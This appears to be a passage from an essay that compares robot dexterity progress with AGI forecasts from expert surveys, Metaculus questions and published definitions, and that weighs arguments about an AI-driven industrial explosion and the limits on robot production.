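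Later results partly support each side. π0.7 runs on robots with simple two-fingered grippers, and the inputs Ai and colleagues list include camera images and joint positions but no touch readings. It can still peel vegetables and make espresso, which counts against the idea that dexterity always needs touch, though the model learned from robot demonstrations as well as from human video. In Brooks's favour, Figure, one of the companies he criticised, has added the kind of touch sensor he thought was missing. The inputs to its Helix 02 include fingertip touch sensors and cameras in the palms.

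Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had proposed a set of 15 tasks that an eight-year-old can do, such as peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out, and Brooks used it to show how far robots had to go. Three and a half months after Holson published the list, Physical Intelligence had shown a robot doing ten of them. According to Understanding AI, the robot succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Turning the sock inside out alone required 176 demonstrations, about eight hours of data. Brooks seems to have underestimated how soon a robot could do such things at all, but not how far it would be from doing them as well as a person.

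Brooks also thought that human-sized walking robots were too dangerous to have near people, and he advised staying three metres away. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and that mass falls twice as far, so the fall releases about 16 times as much energy. A reply apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, gave 24 months as a conservative estimate of how long it would take before an industrial robot could safely leave its enclosure and work among people. Brooks doubted it would happen that soon. Memo avoids part of the problem by having wheels, which Brooks had expected future "humanoids" to have.

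He also forecast that humanoids with even minimal dexterity would not be used profitably for more than ten years. In a ten-month pilot in 2025, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's factory in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. The robot did useful work, but BMW installed extra barriers around it and the pilot may have lost money, so the forecast has not yet failed.

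### How much general models can help

Understanding AI expects the remaining problems to take "many years — maybe even decades" to solve. Robots still need new training for small changes. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026, a robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and its makers had to retrain it for every new product. Long tasks are also a problem. Most impressive demonstrations last a few minutes, while rebuilding an engine takes hours, and one of the most advanced robot models had a memory covering only the last 15 minutes.

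General-purpose models might solve the second problem. Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave long plans to general AI companies. Understanding AI doubts that the work divides so neatly, because people often change a plan after a step teaches them something. Someone fitting kitchen cabinets may discover that the wall is crooked and have to change every later measurement. Shakey's builders met a simple version of this problem when their robot followed its plans without checking the results. The problem is still difficult, but a language model can revise a plan if the robot reports what went wrong.

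The Hindustan Times article describes an experiment with Astra, a general model that OpenAI did not design to control machines. When connected to a robot arm and given video from the robot's point of view, Astra taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Painting requires fairly little precision, since a two-millimetre error that does no harm to a picture might spill a full glass. Still, this reverses the route claim, which holds that building ever more skilled robots is the best way to general intelligence. Developers obtained general ability from text, pictures and software, and are now using it to make robots more capable.

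Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues that once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to combine them into complex tasks. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself, which is very optimistic. His argument is reasonable, but the date depends almost entirely on when robots become that reliable. Memo is reliable enough at laundry, but no robot is yet reliable enough at housework in general.

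Cheaper robots should help, because they mean larger fleets and more data. Righetti's laboratory has a humanoid that cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent machine now costs about $50,000. Progress on Holson's second list of tasks, released in January 2026, will show whether skill is keeping up. The list includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could not find anyone who had announced a solution to any of the tasks, though making beds was one of the three chores in Figure's September tests.

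## 2005 to 2026: how forecasts of human-level AI treat physical work

Because language models are so far ahead of robots, a forecaster's date for human-level AI depends heavily on whether the machine has to do physical work. In the second half of 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI system in September 2027, but did not expect one that could also assemble a model car until November 2030. Most surveys of experts have blurred this distinction, so their results are harder to compare than they appear.

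### Surveys and their definitions

Surveys of experts became frequent again after 2005, more than thirty years after Michie's. In 2005 the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge asked contributors to a series of technology conferences when people would be able to build a machine equivalent to the human brain. The median answer was 2085. The question was presumably about thinking and not physical skill, since it referred only to the brain.

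In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when to expect a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 people who answered were leading AI experts. Another 72 had attended a conference on AGI and may have been inclined to expect it early.

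Later surveys raised the requirement from most work to all or nearly all of it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 researchers' answers to a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who repeated it in 2022 and 2023. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked about all the tasks that people do for pay. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey about "every or almost every task". These definitions neither mention nor exclude physical work, but the Forecasting Research Institute explicitly excluded it in 2026.

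| Year of survey | What machines must be able to do | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2138 |
| 2018 | 90% of the tasks people do for pay | 2043 |
| 2018 | 99% of those tasks | 2068 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task | 2060 |
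| 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

In the 2018 survey, respondents thought machines could already do 21.5% of paid tasks, and they expected the share to reach 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. The rise from 90% to 99% would therefore take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. A forecast for "every task" depends on when machines can do the hardest tasks, so physical work matters a lot if those tasks are physical.

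### Why 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey asked some of them, chosen at random, about tasks and others about occupations. Both groups estimated when "unaided machines" could do the work better and more cheaply than people. They were told to judge what was feasible, not what businesses would adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage.

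The 69-year difference is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Grace meant "task" broadly enough to count a whole occupation as one complicated task.

Some of the difference probably comes from how the dates were calculated. Each respondent gave three combinations of year and probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to them. They then averaged everyone's curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%, which is not the same as the middle respondent's answer. A pessimistic minority has a large effect on that year. If 40% of respondents think something has almost no chance this century, the other 60% have to be 83% sure of it before the average reaches 50%. The average curve may be rising very slowly by then,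 so a small change of opinion can move the date by decades. This may be why the date for occupations went from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116. The years with a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

Grace and colleagues suggested, as one possible explanation, that respondents may have pictured manual labour when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Other answers in the same survey count against this as the main reason, because respondents expected robots to be capable of several kinds of physical work before 2047. They gave at least even odds that within ten years a robot would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. They gave at least even odds over the same period to a robot assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, and to a two-legged robot beating the fastest human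 runners over five kilometres of city streets. They expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, by 2040.

The researchers surveyed seem to have thought that intellectual jobs would be automated last. They expected surgeons to be automated after 2047, and AI researchers later still. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last, the five most common categories received 312 answers, of which 217 (70%) were in computing and mathematics, science, or management. Construction and other manual trades were not among the five. The researchers may have placed AI research so late because they knew it well and noticed more of its difficulties.

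Physical work therefore probably explains only a small part of the 69-year gap. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents who were asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those who estimated the probability for fixed numbers of years put it 34 years away. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues left out the suggestion about physical work when they published the survey in a journal in 2025, and still did not know what caused the gap.

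### How the dates look in 2026

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a machine to wire a house in 2040, to routinely prove publishable theorems in 2045, and to solve a famous problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, 24 years before that date, though the survey specified a machine working without human help. No robot can yet wire a house. The robot Memo folds laundry reliably in unfamiliar homes, but the forecast also required a machine to fold as fast as a shop employee.

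The researchers were much too cautious about mathematics, and they wrongly expected AI to automate electrical work first.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different set of respondents for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. A commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

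The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' overall probability is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% around 2057.

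The newer definition leaves out physical work, but the panel's date was no earlier than the 2023 survey's 2047. The two forecasts came from different groups, and the newer definition is demanding in other ways, since a system that fell short in a single office profession would not qualify. The panel may also be too cautious, as Todd found forecasters generally were. Its experts did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time until 2030.

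### A model car on Metaculus

Metaculus offers a closer comparison, because many of the same people can answer both of its questions. The easier one, open since January 2020, does not require a robot. A single system must hold a convincing typed conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college-entrance exam and learn an old video game.

The harder question requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* explains that the judges can also send images and audio. The system must also do well at exam questions and programming problems, and demonstrate what Forecasting AI Futures calls general robotic capabilities by assembling a scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car.

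In late October 2025, the median forecast for the harder question on Metaculus was June 2033. It was April 2033 on 26 February 2026, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and September 2032 by 15 March. The latest figure, from the second half of 2026, is 8 November 2030, more than two and a half years earlier than the October 2025 forecast.

The forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which does not require a robot, has been less steady. An early median was 11 December 2026. By mid-2026 the median had slipped to 23 June 2028, and it then moved earlier, to 3 September 2027.

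The latest medians are just over three years apart. The model car task probably adds no more than that, because the harder question also has a stricter conversation test. Both forecasts are very uncertain. The middle half of the distribution runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for the question without a robot, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the question with one.

The three-year figure is also little evidence about general physical ability, since a company could train a robot on this particular kit. The rule that one system must pass every part makes a purpose-built machine less useful, but developers could still include the kit in a general model's training.

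### What counts as AGI now

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI using a score from 0 to 100%, with ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, counting for 10% each. The definition leaves out motor skill and touch. Its nearest thing to a physical task is moving a pointer, such as a computer mouse, quickly and accurately. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

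Hendrycks and colleagues based the ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities. The theory also covers physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from it that includes touch, awareness of bodily movement, motor skill and motor speed. Adding those four with equal weight would limit a program without a body to 71% and lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 41%. Neither score is more correct, but the 57% is of little use for predicting when machines will do electricians' work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

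*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it. An employer would care about this even for office work.

Two founders of DeepMind also define AGI by cognitive abilities. Demis Hassabis uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal article *'It's Soon'* reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which would be late 2028 to late 2029.

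Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected "full AGI", which includes feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. If it arrived at the end of 2027 and his earlier interval still held, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis therefore seems more optimistic than Legg, although Legg's date for minimal AGI sounds earlier.

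Definitions based on paid work require more physical ability. Grace's questions cover all paid work, as Nilsson's employment test did. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires AGI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves it unclear how much manual work it could fail at. If Legg and Hassabis are right about their dates and robots improve slowly, AGI by their definitions could exist for years while plumbing still requires human workers.

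### Forecasts in which robots follow software

Some forecasters expect that delay to be short, because AI would do the work of improving robots. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and far exceeds human ability by the end of the year. Companies then convert car factories, and robot production reaches about a million a month roughly a year later. The scenario was faster than some of its authors considered most likely. Epoch AI reports that Lifland's median for AGI was at one point around 2031.

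Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, calls the physical stage an "industrial explosion". In a 2025 essay of that title, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could first raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Next would come robot factories that build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year at first. Machines that assemble products atom by atom would be faster still. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week, as well as the limits that natural resources would set. Ten doublings, which multiply output about a thousandfold, would take ten years at the yearly rate and ten weeks at the weekly rate.

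AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure, concluding that physical output would double roughly every year if machines did all the labour. It bases this on official US tables of what each industry buys from every other, which show how much steel, machinery and electricity the economy needs to produce more of them.

All of this depends on the premise that AI capable of intellectual work could soon do physical work too. The article calls building the necessary machinery "relatively straightforward". That may be true of motors and frames, but it is much less obvious for touch and dexterity. Progress there seems to require a lot of experience with real objects, and faster thinking does not speed up physical events. Supporters can reply that very capable AI might design better simulations or learn from far fewer trials, though nobody has shown this for housework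 yet.

### How many robots could factories make?

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, set aside the question of skill by assuming that robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They then asked how many of them companies could produce by the end of 2030 with ordinary managers and engineers in charge.

They estimated that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that rate, output would reach about 75 million a year in 2031, but they distrusted this trend because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of industrial robot arms, a more mature product, takes about eight years to double.

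New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. The tightest limit on parts is the supply of precision gears, called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one type, planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of these a year, enough for

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

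even if nobody else bought any. Suppliers could expand, since the gears don't require the extreme precision of computer chips. But more dexterous hands might triple the number of reducers in each robot.

Denain and Rivière concluded that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million was plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. *AI 2027* has production reaching a million a month, or 12 million a year, which is about 750 times the output of 2025. That is near the top of Denain and Rivière's range, and the scenario reaches it in about a third of the time. One could reply that superintelligent AI would run factories much better than people do, a possibility that Denain and Rivière deliberately left out.

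### The case that physical work will slow everything down

Sceptics of an industrial explosion expect the remaining human work to limit what AI can do for the economy. If a fraction *s* of the work behind a product is intellectual, and AI makes that part instant and free while the rest takes as long as before, output can grow by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *s*)

When *s* is a half, output doubles and then stops growing. A builder with perfect free plans still has to lay the bricks.

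Two things make this limit less strict. Office workers who lose their jobs can take up physical work, and AI can make physical work more productive through better tools and instructions. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold increase needs a great deal of both, and it is hard to see how instructions alone would let an experienced electrician wire several times as many houses.

Forecasters who study manual jobs also stress the number of machines required. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one forecaster points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. If a robot worked 140 hours a week, it could replace three and a half people working 40 hours each. Replacing all seven million workers would then take two million robots, 125 times the number of humanoids that companies made in 2025.

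Many economists expect moderate effects even if AI advances quickly. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a March 2026 survey on the share of American adults who work or are looking for work, which was 62.6% in 2025. The median forecast for 2050 was 55% with rapid AI progress and 59.2% with slow progress. The article does not attribute these forecasts to physical work, so it supports the sceptics' conclusion more than their reasoning.

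Metaculus users expect larger changes, but not explosive growth. They forecast that five years after AGI, world output will be growing by 7.4% a year and 39.7% of Americans will have a job. At that rate, output would take almost ten years to double, rather than one. Only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the jobs question. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which reports a pilot survey on similar questions, starts from the observation that experts disagree about whether even automated AI research would transform the economy.

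The sceptics' argument is strong for the first few years after robots become capable, because building factories and making gears takes time however good the software is. Over a longer period, how much physical work robots take over depends mostly on how fast production grows. Suppose, as a rough example, that two billion people do physical work and companies make ten million robots a year, each replacing three and a half workers. Replacing everyone would take 57 years at constant output, but six if output doubled every year.
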